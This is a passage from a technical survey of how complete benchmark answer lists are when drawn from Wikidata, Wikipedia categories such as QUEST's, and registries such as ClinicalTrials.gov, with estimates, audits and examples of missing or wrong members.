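To test the estimates, the researchers randomly chose classes with enough edits and looked for an independent source that gave the true size of each. They measured error as the average distance between the estimate and that count across all periods, giving later periods more weight.

For classes without an outside count, they proposed measuring convergence as the gap between the estimate and the number of members in Wikidata, divided by that number and averaged over the last four periods. They read a value below 0.001 as a sign that the class is complete and a value above 0.1 as a sign that it is incomplete.

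The table gives the results Luggen and colleagues reported for all eight classes, based on 2018 data. The last column gives an approximate final estimate, calculated from the jackknife's convergence value. For example, a convergence value of 0.29 for consoles means the estimate is about 29% above 144.

| Class | In Wikidata | Outside count | Share | Jackknife estimate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
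| Video game consoles | 144 | 184 | 78% | 186 |
| Volcanoes | 1,273 | 1,500 | 85% | 1,600 |
| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 90% | 5,500 |
| Hospitals | 10,215 | 12,090 | 84% | 12,100 |
| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 44% | 644,000 |
| Municipalities of the Czech Republic | 6,256 | 6,258 | 99.97% | 6,270 |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 63 | 93 | 68% | 66 |
| Paintings by Vincent van Gogh | 848 | 864 | 98% | 858 |

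Five of these estimates are within 7% of the outside count. Razniewski and colleagues also describe the method as converging on the true number for five of the eight classes. The jackknife had the lowest error of the four methods in six classes. For hospitals its error was 1,538, compared with 3,945 for using Wikidata's own count as the total. It did worse than Wikidata's own count only for Czech municipalities, because it overestimated their number in the early periods. Luggen and colleagues recommend the jackknife and SOR, but the case for SOR is weaker because it had the largest error of the four for hospitals, mountains and the paintings.

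The cathedrals are the most worrying result for benchmarks, because a short list defined by two conditions is a typical gold set. Wikidata had 63 cathedrals, and the outside count was 93. Yet the four convergence values were between 0.016 and 0.046, well below the threshold that indicates an incomplete class. A benchmark maker who relied on the jackknife would have expected about three missing cathedrals instead of 30. The class had only 387 observations, about six per cathedral, and these probably came from editors who kept returning to the same well-known churches and missed the same others.

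Some of the outside counts are also doubtful. The volcano count comes from a US Geological Survey page about active volcanoes, but the Wikidata class isn't limited to active ones. If some of Wikidata's 1,273 volcanoes are extinct, it lacked more of the active ones than the table implies. The hospital count comes from the European office of the World Health Organization, although the class isn't limited to Europe. The mountain count comes from a page by PeakVisor, which makes a mountain-identification app, and Luggen and colleagues call this number "rather suggestive". The counts for consoles, cathedrals and van Gogh's paintings come from Wikipedia, so they aren't fully independent of Wikidata. The Czech count is much firmer because it comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes data on local government.

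The shares in the table are also ratios of two totals, not recall, because the researchers didn't match the names on the two lists. A church misclassified as a cathedral would count towards the 63.

These figures describe Wikidata in 2018, when it had about 55 million items. It now has more than twice as many, so the individual counts are out of date. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison for the same eight classes. A new query could count the cathedrals now in Wikidata in seconds, but someone would still have to establish the true number for the same date.

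### Estimates without a known total

Later work shows how much the estimate depends on the formula. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Gender Completeness in Wikipedia*, applied the jackknife and Good-Turing to 4.9 million edits of Wikipedia articles about people, made from 2019 to 2023. Their data had 25 articles on female engineers. The Good-Turing estimate of the full number was also 25, which would make the class complete, while the jackknife estimate was 32, which would make it 78% complete. For male monarchs, the two estimates of completeness were 97% and 74%.

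Patel and colleagues had no true totals, so they couldn't determine which formula was closer. They chose a period of seven days because it gave the lowest convergence values. A low value means the estimate is close to the number of articles that already exist, so this choice favours the conclusion that little is missing.

Another method needs no edit history and relies on Benford's law. In many sets of numbers, such as town populations or river lengths, about 30% of the values start with 1 and about 18% with 2. Razniewski and colleagues describe how researchers use this pattern to find the smallest number of items that would have to join a class for its numbers to fit. Suppose a graph lists 1,000 rivers, only 250 have lengths that start with 1, and the other digits are in the right proportions to each other. At least 73 rivers are then missing, because adding 73 with lengths that start with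 1 would bring the share to 323 of 1,073, or about 30%.

This estimate is only a minimum, and it depends on the real rivers following the law. If the missing rivers had the same mix of first digits as the listed ones, the method would find no gap, even if half the rivers were absent. The method cannot be used for a class whose members have no suitable number, such as cathedrals with no recorded height or capacity.

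### Why administrative units are easier to complete

Luggen and colleagues also published ten randomly chosen classes that looked complete, with very low convergence values, and ten that looked incomplete, with high ones. Six of the ten that looked complete are administrative units, including the 34,937 communes of France, the 739 municipalities of Japan and the 999 townships of Indiana. The ten that looked incomplete include waterfalls, urban beaches, race tracks, local museums, motorcycle manufacturers and red telephone boxes.

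A government decides what counts as a commune, gives each one a name and usually a code, and publishes the full list. One volunteer with a program can then add every commune to Wikidata in a single upload, including the obscure ones. Later changes are made by official decision, so editors know where to find them. No authority decides which streams drop steeply enough to be waterfalls, so editors add waterfalls one at a time, starting with the famous ones, and two careful people could disagree about what counts as one.

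Cathedrals are in between. Each denomination decides which of its buildings are cathedrals, so membership is clear within each one, but no single body keeps a list for all denominations.

A class can also have a low convergence value because its list has stopped growing, even if it is incomplete. The ten classes that looked complete include supernovae, with 5,906 items, and Philippine television series, with 822. Neither class has a fixed size, since astronomers keep discovering supernovae and Philippine broadcasters keep making series. Someone probably uploaded a catalogue of supernovae, and few people have added to it since. A benchmark maker who finds a low value therefore still needs to know what list was uploaded.

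### Completeness statements and stated totals

There is no need to estimate a list's gaps if someone has already checked it against a reliable source. *Managing and Consuming Completeness Information for Wikidata Using COOL-WD* (Prasojo, Darari and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for recording such checks. Its main example is the cantons of Switzerland. Wikidata listed the same 26 cantons as the Swiss government's website, so a user could mark the list as complete, with a link to the source, a name and a date.

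These details matter because a completeness statement can itself be wrong or go out of date, as *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (Darari, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) points out. A statement with a good source and a recent date is the strongest support a gold set can have, since it covers the members themselves and not just their number.

However, each of the tool's statements names only one subject and one property, such as Switzerland and "contains administrative territorial entity". This works for the cantons, which Wikidata lists on Switzerland's own page, but not for the cathedrals in Mexico, because each cathedral is a separate subject. Darari and colleagues excluded statements without a named subject as impractical, such as a claim to know all the children of everyone. Their general theory does allow a statement about every item that is a cathedral and has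 Mexico as its country, but somebody would have to check it against a full list of cathedrals, which is the work the benchmark maker was hoping to avoid.

Several narrow statements of completeness can together prove that a broader answer is complete. In an example about an invented space mission, a graph is stated to list all the crew, Tony and Ted, and all of each man's children. Tony has one child, Toby, and Ted has none. A program can then prove that "Toby" is the complete answer to a query for the crew's children. Darari and colleagues tested such proofs with 1.7 million statements. Even the slowest type of query took about 35 milliseconds, so the main difficulty is getting people to make the statements.

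Prasojo and colleagues collected about 10,000 statements from three main sources. About 7,600 were Wikidata's own "no value" entries, which record that something doesn't exist, such as children of Elizabeth I. These can support an empty answer or an exclusion, but they don't certify a list of members. About 900 came from paid workers, at roughly ten US cents per statement. The workers only searched a limited set of web pages for further facts, because the researchers who hired them considered a real completeness check too difficult.

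The remaining 2,200 or so came from comparing Wikidata with the number of children stated in Wikipedia biographies. Researchers had found these numbers with 30 text patterns, such as "X has Y children". They took Wikidata's list of a person's children to be complete if it had the same number. According to Razniewski and colleagues, this was true of only 2.65% of about 86,000 people. Most of the missing children probably have no Wikipedia article, so editors had little reason to create Wikidata items for them.

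Totals are easier to find than checked lists, and one reliable total can show that a gold set is missing items, as with Marie Curie's awards. But a matching total doesn't prove that the list is right. A list of Mexican cathedrals that omitted the three created in 2019 but included three former ones would still have the right number of entries. The source's criteria also have to match the question's, as in the volcano example.

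### Predicted completeness and Recoin

Other tools estimate how complete a single item's entry is. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that predicts whether a graph lists all of a subject's values for one property, such as all of a person's awards. It combines the subject's popularity with other weak signals, such as whether the number of values has stayed the same in recent versions of the graph and which other properties the entry has. A program learns rules from cases that people have checked and applies them to new ones. In tests on ten properties, F1 scores were 90% to 100% for every property except spouses, where it is hard to tell whether someone had another marriage.

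A benchmark maker could use these predictions to decide which questions about a single person need a manual check. They are less useful for a question such as "Which people won this award?", because they can't cover a winner who has no Wikidata item.

*Recoin* (Balaraman, Razniewski and Nutt, 2018) describes a tool that shows Wikidata's editors how complete an entry is compared with similar ones. For each item, the tool finds the five missing properties that are most common among items of the same class or, for people, the same occupation. It averages the percentages of similar items that have each property and subtracts the result from 100% to get a score. Wikidata listed Larry Sanger, the co-founder of Wikipedia, as a philosopher and a blogger. The five most common properties missing from his entry, including "award received" and "religion", appeared on average in 8.38% of entries for philosophers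 and bloggers, so his entry scored 91.62%.

Recoin measures how many properties an item lacks compared with similar items, so its scores don't show how many members of a class have no item. Balaraman and colleagues scored about 215,000 football players, of whom only 657 reached the top level and 45% were in the lowest two. Removing half the players at random would leave these scores almost unchanged, because the remaining items would compare with each other much as before. A class can also score well when all its items lack the same property, because Recoin counts a property as missing only if similar items have it.

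Recoin can still help with one cause of short gold sets, missing properties. If most cathedral entries have a country and one doesn't, Recoin will list "country" among that entry's missing properties, and an editor can add it. A benchmark maker who already has a list of candidate churches could check them all this way before running the query. Recoin can't help with a church that has no class, because it has nothing to compare the church with.

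Recoin's scores are also a rough guide to the quality of an entry. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) compared them with six other measures, such as how many statements have references and how many other items link to the entry. The correlations were mostly low. In five of six groups of items, Recoin's score correlated most strongly with the number of statements, at 0.57 to 0.64.

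The same study found that thin entries are much more common for some countries than for others. Of 852 Brazilian oil paintings, 48% had entries that Nwachukwu and colleagues call low-richness stubs, which have almost no references or links from other items. None of the 901 French oil paintings did. Among Nigerian writers, 80% of the men and 66% of the women had entries in the lowest group, compared with about a third of British writers. Entries in that group had practically no qualifiers, so a query that relies on start or end dates would often fail for them. The study selected paintings by their recorded country, so the 852 exclude Brazilian paintings whose entries don't record a country.

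## How Wikipedia categories become answer lists

A Wikipedia category is a group of pages on similar subjects, such as "Cities in France". Editors add an article to a category by typing the category's name at the end of the article's text, and the software then lists the article on the category's page. A benchmark maker can copy that list without writing a query. *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) used categories to make answer lists for 3,357 queries, and other researchers still use these lists. But editors choose categories to help readers browse, so they leave out some true members on purpose and include some pages that are only related to the subject.

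### How editors choose categories

A Wikipedia category can only include things that have their own page. For example, a Mexican cathedral with a Wikidata item but no English Wikipedia article can't appear in any English category.

Under Wikipedia's categorization guideline, editors should normally choose categories that match a subject's defining characteristics, the ones that reliable sources commonly and consistently mention. For the painter Caravaggio, "Italian" and "artist" are defining, dark eyebrows would not be, and editors use their judgement for characteristics in between. Caravaggio is also in "Deaths from sepsis", which the guideline gives as an example of a non-defining category. A gold set for "Which painters died of sepsis?" built from that category would therefore include him but could omit another painter whose article's editors thought the cause of death too minor to categorise.

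This policy dates back to at least May 2022, when an archived copy of Wikipedia's guidance on defining characteristics had nearly the same wording. Its guidance on overcategorization, archived that August, adds that not every verifiable fact, or combination of facts, needs a category. A true member can therefore be missing even when every editor has followed the rules.

If a category's page has a description, the description rather than the name defines what belongs. A question based on the name alone may therefore be broader or narrower than the list. Editors can attach a reference or note to a Wikidata statement but not to a category member. Where membership is controversial, the guideline suggests a list article, which can give sources and explanations.

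Wikipedia has so many categories that even careful editors are likely to make mistakes. The English edition had more than 1.4 million in July 2020, according to *Learning optimal Bayesian prior probabilities from data* (2021), which describes choosing among them as daunting for the author of a new article.

### From Paris to the countries of Europe

Under Wikipedia's guideline, editors should put each article in the most specific category that fits, and usually not in the broader ones above it. Paris belongs in "Cities in France", so it doesn't also need to be in "Populated places in France". When a category becomes large, editors often move its articles into subcategories, which is called diffusing. All the articles about individual rivers in "Rivers of Europe" are in subcategories, so a benchmark maker who copied only the category's direct members would find no rivers.

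Other subcategories are non-diffusing, so their articles stay in the parent category too. An actor in "Best Actor Academy Award winners" can also remain in "Film actors". A category may therefore directly contain all of its true members, some of them or none. To recover the rest, a program has to collect the subcategories, then their subcategories, and so on, which produces the category's transitive closure.

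The closure also includes pages that don't fit. The table follows one real chain of categories, each a subcategory of the one below it.

| Starting category | Links down to the category that holds Paris | Does Paris fit the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Cities in France | 0 | Yes |
| Populated places in France | 1 | Yes |
| Geography of France | 2 | Only as a related subject |
| France | 3 | Only as a related subject |
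| Countries in Europe | 4 | No |

Wikipedia's categorization guideline distinguishes set categories, whose members are all of one kind, from topic categories, which hold anything related to a subject. "Operas" is a set category for individual operas, while "Opera" is a topic category that can also include articles about singing or staging. The set category "Countries in Europe" contains the topic category "France" as a subcategory. A program that follows this link collects French cities and rivers along with the countries, even though no editor has made a mistake.

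Stopping at every topic category would help. Their names can help identify them, since topic categories should have singular names and set categories plural ones. But editors sometimes combine the two types. "Voivodeships of Poland" holds articles about both individual provinces and the system of provinces. Even an ordinary set category may include a general article on the subject or a list page, and a benchmark maker has to remove both.

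Links between set categories can also let in wrong pages. Under the guideline, editors should make sure that a subcategory's members belong to the parent, "with possibly a few exceptions". If 5% of the members were exceptions at each of four links, only about 81% of the pages at the bottom would fit the category at the top.

### How far the subcategories drift

In practice the loss can be much greater. *WikiCSSH* (2021) measured it while extracting computer science subject headings from Wikipedia's categories. One method filtered the categories by community detection, which finds groups of closely linked items. All the categories it kept at the first three levels belonged to computer science, but the share fell to 36% at level 4, 17% at level 5, 7% at level 6 and 1% at level 7.

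Adding a text-based classifier and a set of rules raised precision at level 7 to 82%, but it also removed relevant categories, and recall at level 5 fell from 100% to 79%. These figures count categories, not articles, and come from computer science, which is a broad topic. A narrow set category such as "1991 novels" has fewer levels of subcategories in which to drift off topic. The figures therefore show the risk of following subcategories many levels down, but they aren't an error rate for every category.

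Other researchers have had to check subcategories by hand. *How Inclusive Are Wikipedia's Hyperlinks in Articles Covering Polarizing Topics?* (2020) collected articles on subjects such as abortion, starting from categories like "Anti-abortion movement". The researchers found that subcategories were often redundant or not entirely related to the parent, and they discarded any whose name had no keyword for the topic. Such a filter can lose articles that belong to the topic but that editors filed under a subcategory with a differently worded name.

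*World Literature According to Wikipedia* (2017) describes a similar search for writers, where it was hard to find them without also collecting many non-writers. The results depended strongly on the starting category and the rules for stopping. The settings couldn't simply be reused for other languages, because each edition of Wikipedia has its own category structure.

Editors have also created loops in some chains, although the guideline forbids making a category a subcategory of one of its own subcategories, except for maintenance purposes. In an experiment on French Wikipedia, *Wikipedia Arborification and Stratified Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2012) followed one randomly chosen path of category links from each of 2,782,242 pages. About 78% of the paths ended in a loop. Many paths can end in the same few loops near the top of the hierarchy, so this figure is not the share of categories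 that were faulty.

One of the loops joined "Zoologie" and "Animal", each of which was a subcategory of the other. A program can avoid running forever by visiting each category only once, but it would still collect the same list from either starting point, so a question about animals and a question about zoology would have the same answers.

### How QUEST builds its queries

QUEST tests whether a search system can find all the Wikipedia pages that satisfy a query. Malaviya and colleagues used a June 2022 version of Wikipedia and chose four domains: films, books, plants and animals. The collection has 325,505 entities, each with the text of its Wikipedia page. The researchers removed the category names from the pages, so a system has to judge from the text whether a page fits.

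They took the closure of each relevant category as its answer set, then combined categories in seven ways. In the table, A, B and C are categories.

| Template | Meaning | Example from QUEST |
|---|---|---|
| A | One category | 2004 German novels |
| A ∪ B | Either category | Trees of Manitoba or Subarctic America |
| A ∩ B | Both categories | Italian crime films set in the 1970's |
| A \ B | The first but not the second | Indian sport films that are not about cricket |
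| A ∪ B ∪ C | Any of three | Novels set in Nanjing, Hebei, or Jiangsu |
| A ∩ B ∩ C | All three | 2020's drama films shot in cleveland |
| A ∩ B \ C | The first two but not the third | Epic films about Christianity not set in Israel |

The researchers limited every initial answer set to between 2 and 20 members so that people could check them all. For A \ B, both categories needed more than 50 members, but A had to have fewer than 200 and B fewer than 10,000, because very large categories tend to omit many of their true members. If a page in A also belongs in B but is missing from it, the page wrongly stays in the answer, as in a Wikidata query with an exclusion.

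For A ∩ B, the researchers say only that each category must have more than 50 pages. A query can therefore combine two very large categories that share no more than 20 pages, even though the upper limits were meant to avoid the gaps in such large categories.

Next, crowd workers reworded each query to sound natural. Three others checked whether the new version was fluent, plausible as a real search and equivalent to the original. This step removed about 11% of the queries. It protects against bad wording, but the workers compared each new query with the original, not with the descriptions on the category pages. If a category had an unusual scope, both versions could misstate it in the same way.

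### What the relevance labels measured

In the last step, workers read the page of each listed answer and rated it "definitely not", "likely not", "likely" or "definitely" relevant to the query. They also marked the sentences that supported each part of the query. Malaviya and colleagues did this only for films and books, because judging plants and animals required too much scientific knowledge. The lists for the 1,591 plant and animal queries therefore come directly from the categories.

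The researchers removed every answer that workers rated as likely or definitely not relevant, about 23.7% of the query-document pairs. A film or book list that started with 20 answers would have lost about five on average. The finished lists have about nine answers for films and books and about twelve for plants and animals. These removals probably explain part of the difference, though the categories also differ in size.

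The workers often disagreed, so the 23.7% figure can't be taken as the share of category assignments that are mistakes. In a pilot study on films, three people rated each of 905 pairs. All three agreed on whether the pair was relevant in 61.4% of cases. In the other 38.6%, one rater disagreed with the other two, so whether the answer belonged on the list could depend on who rated it.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing P, the share of rater pairs that agree, with Pₑ, the share that would agree if people assigned the same mix of labels at random:

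κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The pilot's kappa was 0.43. We can see roughly where such a number comes from by treating the labels as a choice between two options. Three raters form three pairs. All three pairs agree when the raters are unanimous, but only one pair agrees when one rater dissents. The share of agreeing pairs, P, is therefore 0.614 + 0.386/3, or about 0.74.

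Suppose two-thirds of the labels were on the relevant side. The probability that two random labels match would be (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.56. Kappa would then be (0.74 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.4, which is close to the published value. This means the raters' agreement was a little less than halfway between chance and full agreement. The pilot came before the main labelling, and Malaviya and colleagues give no kappa for the final data.

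### Three reasons to reject an answer

An answer may be rejected because it is in the wrong category, its page lacks the evidence, or people interpret a criterion differently. QUEST's labels don't separate these causes. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) provide better evidence in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*. They rechecked the answers to 100 of QUEST's film and book questions against the full Wikipedia pages and outside sources such as IMDb, and sorted the answers into clear matches, debatable cases and clear mismatches.

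In their published verdicts, 26 answers from the original gold sets, spread over 21 questions, are clear mismatches. Another 39 answers, on 27 questions, are debatable, though some of those may have come from the language models they were testing and not from QUEST. For 12 of the 100 questions, no clear match remained among the 328 pages in their version of the test.

One clear mismatch was *Hitman's Wife's Bodyguard*, which was on the answer list for a question about 2023 action comedies, superhero comedies of the 2020s, and *Guardians of the Galaxy* films. It is a 2021 action comedy, and Scales and colleagues accepted it as an answer to another question about 2021. An editor may have chosen the wrong category, or a worker may have changed the meaning when rewording the query, but the verdicts don't record which happened.

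Another mismatch is *Victory at Entebbe*, a film about the rescue of hostages in Uganda that appears on the list of 1970s television films set in Palestine. Drift through subcategories may explain this. A category about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict would reasonably include the film, and a link from that category to one for films set in Palestine would be enough to add it to the list.

A different problem is that an answer may be correct even though its page lacks evidence for it. Suppose a film was shot in Paris and is in the right category, but its article describes only the plot and cast. Under Wikipedia's guideline, an article should make clear why it is in each category, but not every article does. QUEST's workers could use some background knowledge and do a little research, so one might keep the film and another remove it. Even among the answers that stayed, about 30% had only partial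 evidence on the page.

Removing the film is reasonable if the test measures how well a system reads the supplied pages. It is harder to justify if the same list is used to score an agent that searches the whole web, because the agent could find the filming location in an interview and have its correct answer marked wrong. QAMPARI's filter for text evidence has the same effect.

Categories for works "about" something often have disputed criteria. Scales and colleagues called it debatable whether *Madame Bovary* is a social psychology book of the 1850s and whether *Elizabeth*, the 1998 film about the English queen, is a film about security and surveillance. People agree on what happens in each story but disagree on how large a part a theme must play for a work to count as being about it, so more research wouldn't settle either case.

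Nationality and location can be just as uncertain. The animated film *Moomins and the Comet Chase* was a clear match for a question about Finnish films but debatable for one about Polish or Belgian films. For a second set of questions, the researchers judged which films were "shot in the US". They accepted the animated *Batman: The Killing Joke* but called *Hotel Transylvania*, also animated, debatable. There may be a good reason for the difference, for example where the studios worked, but the question doesn't include a definition of "shot" for films made without a camera on location. Scales and colleagues left debatable answers out of their scoring, so including them didn't raise or lower a system's score.

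### Members that editors never filed

The relevance labels, like the crowd workers' checks in QAMPARI, can only remove answers from a list. Scales and colleagues added answers that language models had proposed, but they did not check pages that were on neither QUEST's list nor any model's list.

A random sample is a poor way to find missing members. *Learning optimal Bayesian prior probabilities from data* points out that the chance of an article being in any given category is usually below 0.001, so a sample with enough miscategorised articles would be too large to review by hand. In QUEST, if a query has twelve true answers and its list has ten of them, a reviewer would have to read, on average, about 163,000 of the 325,505 pages for each missing answer found. This is probably why studies of categories more often measure wrong members than missing ones.

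A missing category assignment is easier to notice when a query excludes that category than when a query has no exclusion, because the exclusion can leave a wrong answer on the list. One question asks for non-supernatural fantasy films about people on television, and its original list included *Bubba Ho-Tep*. Scales and colleagues rejected the film for this question and listed it elsewhere as a clear match for "supernatural films". Most likely, editors hadn't put it in the category that the query excluded.

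Malaviya and colleagues describe the recall of the category lists as relatively high, but when they audited system errors, they found correct answers that were missing from the categories.

### QUEST's lists in later benchmarks

Researchers still use the lists in several forms. The 100 questions that Scales and colleagues checked came from LOFT, a 2024 collection of tests for models that can read very long inputs. *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* (Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas, 2025) used QUEST's original categories and set operations to test ways of representing "and", "or" and "not" in a search query.

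*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen search methods on QUEST and a variant of it. The paper incorrectly states that QUEST's gold sets come from Wikidata. The mistake doesn't change its scores, but it could mislead a reader who wants to know what the lists omit. A missing "country" statement in Wikidata has no direct effect on a Wikipedia category, so adding the statement wouldn't repair QUEST's list.

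They also built a test from 50,000 invented people, each with a stated list of likes, so that a program could calculate every gold set exactly. The best method on QUEST found about 42% of the listed answers in its first 100 results, but less than 2% on the new test. The invented descriptions also differ greatly from Wikipedia articles, so the complete lists alone can't explain the drop. The researchers attribute it to methods relying on related meanings without checking each condition.

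Killingback and Zamani (2025) were more selective in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*. One of the eight search tasks in their benchmark, CRUMB, comes from QUEST. They kept only the film and book queries from QUEST's test set, since only those had human relevance labels, and removed any that workers hadn't rated as highly natural and fluent. This left 423 queries, with an average of about eight answers each.

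CRUMB also has a stricter rule for relevance than QUEST. A rating of "likely relevant" counts as one point and "definitely relevant" as two, and an answer needs an average above 1.5. A page that every rater called "likely relevant" would therefore count as correct in QUEST but not in CRUMB.

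## Official registries and other authoritative lists as answer keys

An official registry has legal backing that Wikidata and Wikipedia lack, but it can still be incomplete. For some sets, such as French communes or licensed banks, an official decision creates each member, so the official list can omit one only through a clerical error or a delay in publication. Other registries record things that can exist without being registered. A clinical trial registry, for example, can miss trials whose organisers didn't have to register them, or had to but didn't.

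A question has to match what the registry covers. A register of licensed banks gives a complete answer to "Which banks hold a licence in this country?" but not to "Which companies take deposits in this country?", because some companies may do so illegally, without a licence. *Ko-WideSearch* avoids much of this problem by requiring its sets to have official bounds.

### Which trials have to be on ClinicalTrials.gov

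ClinicalTrials.gov is a public registry of medical studies run by the US National Library of Medicine. Researchers can register a study there at any time, even after it has ended, according to the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*. US law requires registration only for some trials. The details are in eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), part of the online text of the federal regulations. A drug trial that began on or after 18 January 2017 must be on the registry if it meets four conditions:

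- It assigns participants to treatments under a plan, instead of only observing them.
- It is not in phase 1, the earliest stage of testing a drug in people.
- It studies a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.
- It has a site in the United States, tests a product made there and exported for the trial, or has an FDA number for investigating a new drug.

A similar rule covers medical devices but exempts small feasibility studies. Neither rule covers a trial of psychotherapy or exercise that involves no drug or device.

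Researchers register many exempt trials to meet other requirements. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires registration of every trial it funds, including those in phase 1, according to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (2026). Many medical journals publish only trials that were registered before enrollment began. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 993 trials of this class of diabetes drugs, 287 of them in phase 1. Nobody can tell from the registry how many other exempt trials are missing.

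Gupta and colleagues give "Identify all clinical trials for mRNA vaccines initiated in 2024" as an example of a task that needs an exhaustive search. That request is much broader than the legal duty to register, so a gold set taken from ClinicalTrials.gov would omit any exempt phase 1 or foreign trial that nobody registered voluntarily. Under the regulations, a trial begins when the first participant enrols, but a reader could also take "initiated" to mean approved or announced.

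### Trials that nobody registered

To count unregistered trials, researchers need a list from outside the registries. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) uses the files of ethics committees, which review trials before they start. It covers 347 randomised trials that committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada approved in 2016, excluding phase 1 trials, pilot trials and trials that never enrolled anyone. About eight and a half years after approval, pairs of reviewers searched for each trial in ClinicalTrials.gov, two other registries and the World Health Organization's combined database, and then on Google.

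They found no registration for 20 of the trials, or 5.8%. The share was 9.0% for trials without an industry sponsor and 2.8% for those with one. The overall share had been almost the same among trials approved in 2012, at 5.9%.

Eighteen of the 20 unregistered trials also had no published results. An agent searching the web would probably not find them, so most would be hidden omissions rather than false errors.

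In the 5.8% figure, a trial counts as registered if it was in any registry. A benchmark maker who used only ClinicalTrials.gov would miss more trials. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (2018) examined 486 trials published in high-impact journals, about half of which had a US site. Of the 486, 439 were in some registry, but only 383 (79% of the sample) were on ClinicalTrials.gov. Because all the trials were published, an agent could find the missing 21% and have each one marked wrong.

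The registration rate also varies widely between fields and journals. *Registration of published randomized trials* (2018) combined 31 studies and estimated that researchers had registered about half of published randomised trials, with rates from 21% to 100% in individual studies. Many of those trials are now old, so the average is a poor guide to current ones, but the range is a reason to check the rate in a particular field before using a registry as an answer key.

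### Late registration and delayed publication

A registered trial can still be missing on the day someone copies the list. The organisers of a drug trial have 21 days after the first participant enrols to register it, and the registry then has up to 30 days to publish the record. The rules therefore allow a trial to recruit for 51 days before it appears. But the registry usually publishes a record two to five working days after the organisers submit a version that passes review.

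The delay can be far longer for a trial of a device that the FDA has not yet approved or cleared. The registry withholds the record until approval or clearance unless the organisers agree to earlier publication, so a trial can be properly registered and open to patients but absent from the public list for years.

Many organisers also register late. In the study of diabetes drugs, 68% of trials met the 21-day deadline. The others registered a median of 106.5 days after they started, and a quarter of them took almost a year or longer. The law didn't require all of these trials to register, so not every late trial broke it, but a gold set built before they registered would still have missed them. Among NIH-funded trials, up to 16–18% were late between 2019 and 2022, according to figures cited in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting*. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California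 universities* (2025) found that the share registered in advance rose from 52% for trials that finished collecting their main data in 2014 to 71% for those that did so in 2017.

Late registration does the most harm to questions about the present. A list of trials that began in 2024 would have been shorter in January 2025 than it is now, because some organisers had not yet registered their trials. The start date itself can also change. *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* found that organisers had changed the recorded start date of about a third of late-registered trials (1,943 of 5,759). The median change moved the date 29 days later, which could move a trial from December 2024 to January 2025 and off the list.

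### Trials that only appear to be recruiting

Organisers must report a change in recruitment status within 30 days. Researchers have used several methods to check whether they do, and each method catches different errors.

The simplest check compares a trial's status with the completion date in the same record. *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Data Source for Semi-Automated Point-Of-Care Trial Eligibility Screening* (2014) searched for trials listed as recruiting or about to start. The completion date had already passed for 46% of the cataract trials, 19% of the rheumatoid arthritis trials, 15% of the neuroblastoma (a childhood cancer) trials and 14% of the trials of the cancer drug Gleevec. Some of these trials may have been running late, in which case the date was wrong rather than the status.

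Some apparent errors also fall within the 30 days that organisers have to update a record. *Computerized monitoring of COVID-19 trials, studies and registries in ClinicalTrials.gov registry* (2020) found 106 studies listed as ongoing after their main completion date, but only 12 were more than 30 days past it. The problem is much larger over a longer period. *The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* followed 490 early COVID-19 trials for two years. By August 2022, 91% had passed their completion date, and more than a third of those were still labelled as recruiting. Nobody had updated 24% of the records since registration.

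Fleminger and Goldacre (2018), in *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies*, used identification numbers and exact titles to match trials on ClinicalTrials.gov with the same trials on the European Union's register. Of the 10,492 matched trials with a comparable status, 16.2% were listed as completed on one registry and ongoing on the other. The researchers assumed that the "ongoing" record was outdated, because somebody has to change a record to "completed" by hand. On that assumption, 33.9% of the trials listed as ongoing in the EU register had finished, compared with 5.1% on ClinicalTrials.gov. The EU has since moved new trials to a different system, so the 33.9% figure describes the old register.

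This method misses every trial that is outdated in both registries, so 5.1% is a minimum. *Discrepancies between ClinicalTrials.gov recruitment status and actual trial status* (Jones, Safferman and colleagues, 2017) checked the registry against published papers instead. Two investigators took a random sample of phase 2 to 4 trials registered between 2010 and 2012 and searched the literature for each one still listed as ongoing. Fleminger and Goldacre report that 34 of these 92 trials (37%) already had published results. Those trials were several years old, so a list that included newer ones would probably have an error rate below 37% but still well above 5.1%.

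ClinicalTrials.gov limits how long a finished trial can stay listed as recruiting. If a trial has passed its completion date and nobody has verified its status for two years, the registry changes the status to "unknown" and treats the study as closed. This removes many finished trials from the recruiting list, but also any open trials whose organisers failed to update the record. *Repurposing of NKA inhibitors*, a review of trials of a group of heart drugs, found 38 with this status.

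### What a list of recruiting trials loses and keeps

Suppose a benchmark task is to find all trials now recruiting patients with a certain disease, and the gold set comes from ClinicalTrials.gov. The table shows how several kinds of trial without NIH funding would affect the gold set.

| Trial | Recruiting now? | On the registry's recruiting list? | Do the rules allow this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 trial that nobody registered | Yes | No | Yes |
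| Phase 3 trial run entirely in Japan with a Japanese drug, registered only there | Yes | No | Yes |
| US phase 2 drug trial that enrolled its first patient ten days ago | Yes | No | Yes |
| US trial of an unapproved device, registered but unpublished | Yes | No | Yes |
| US phase 3 drug trial running late, with a record last verified three years ago | Yes | No, because its status is "unknown" | No |
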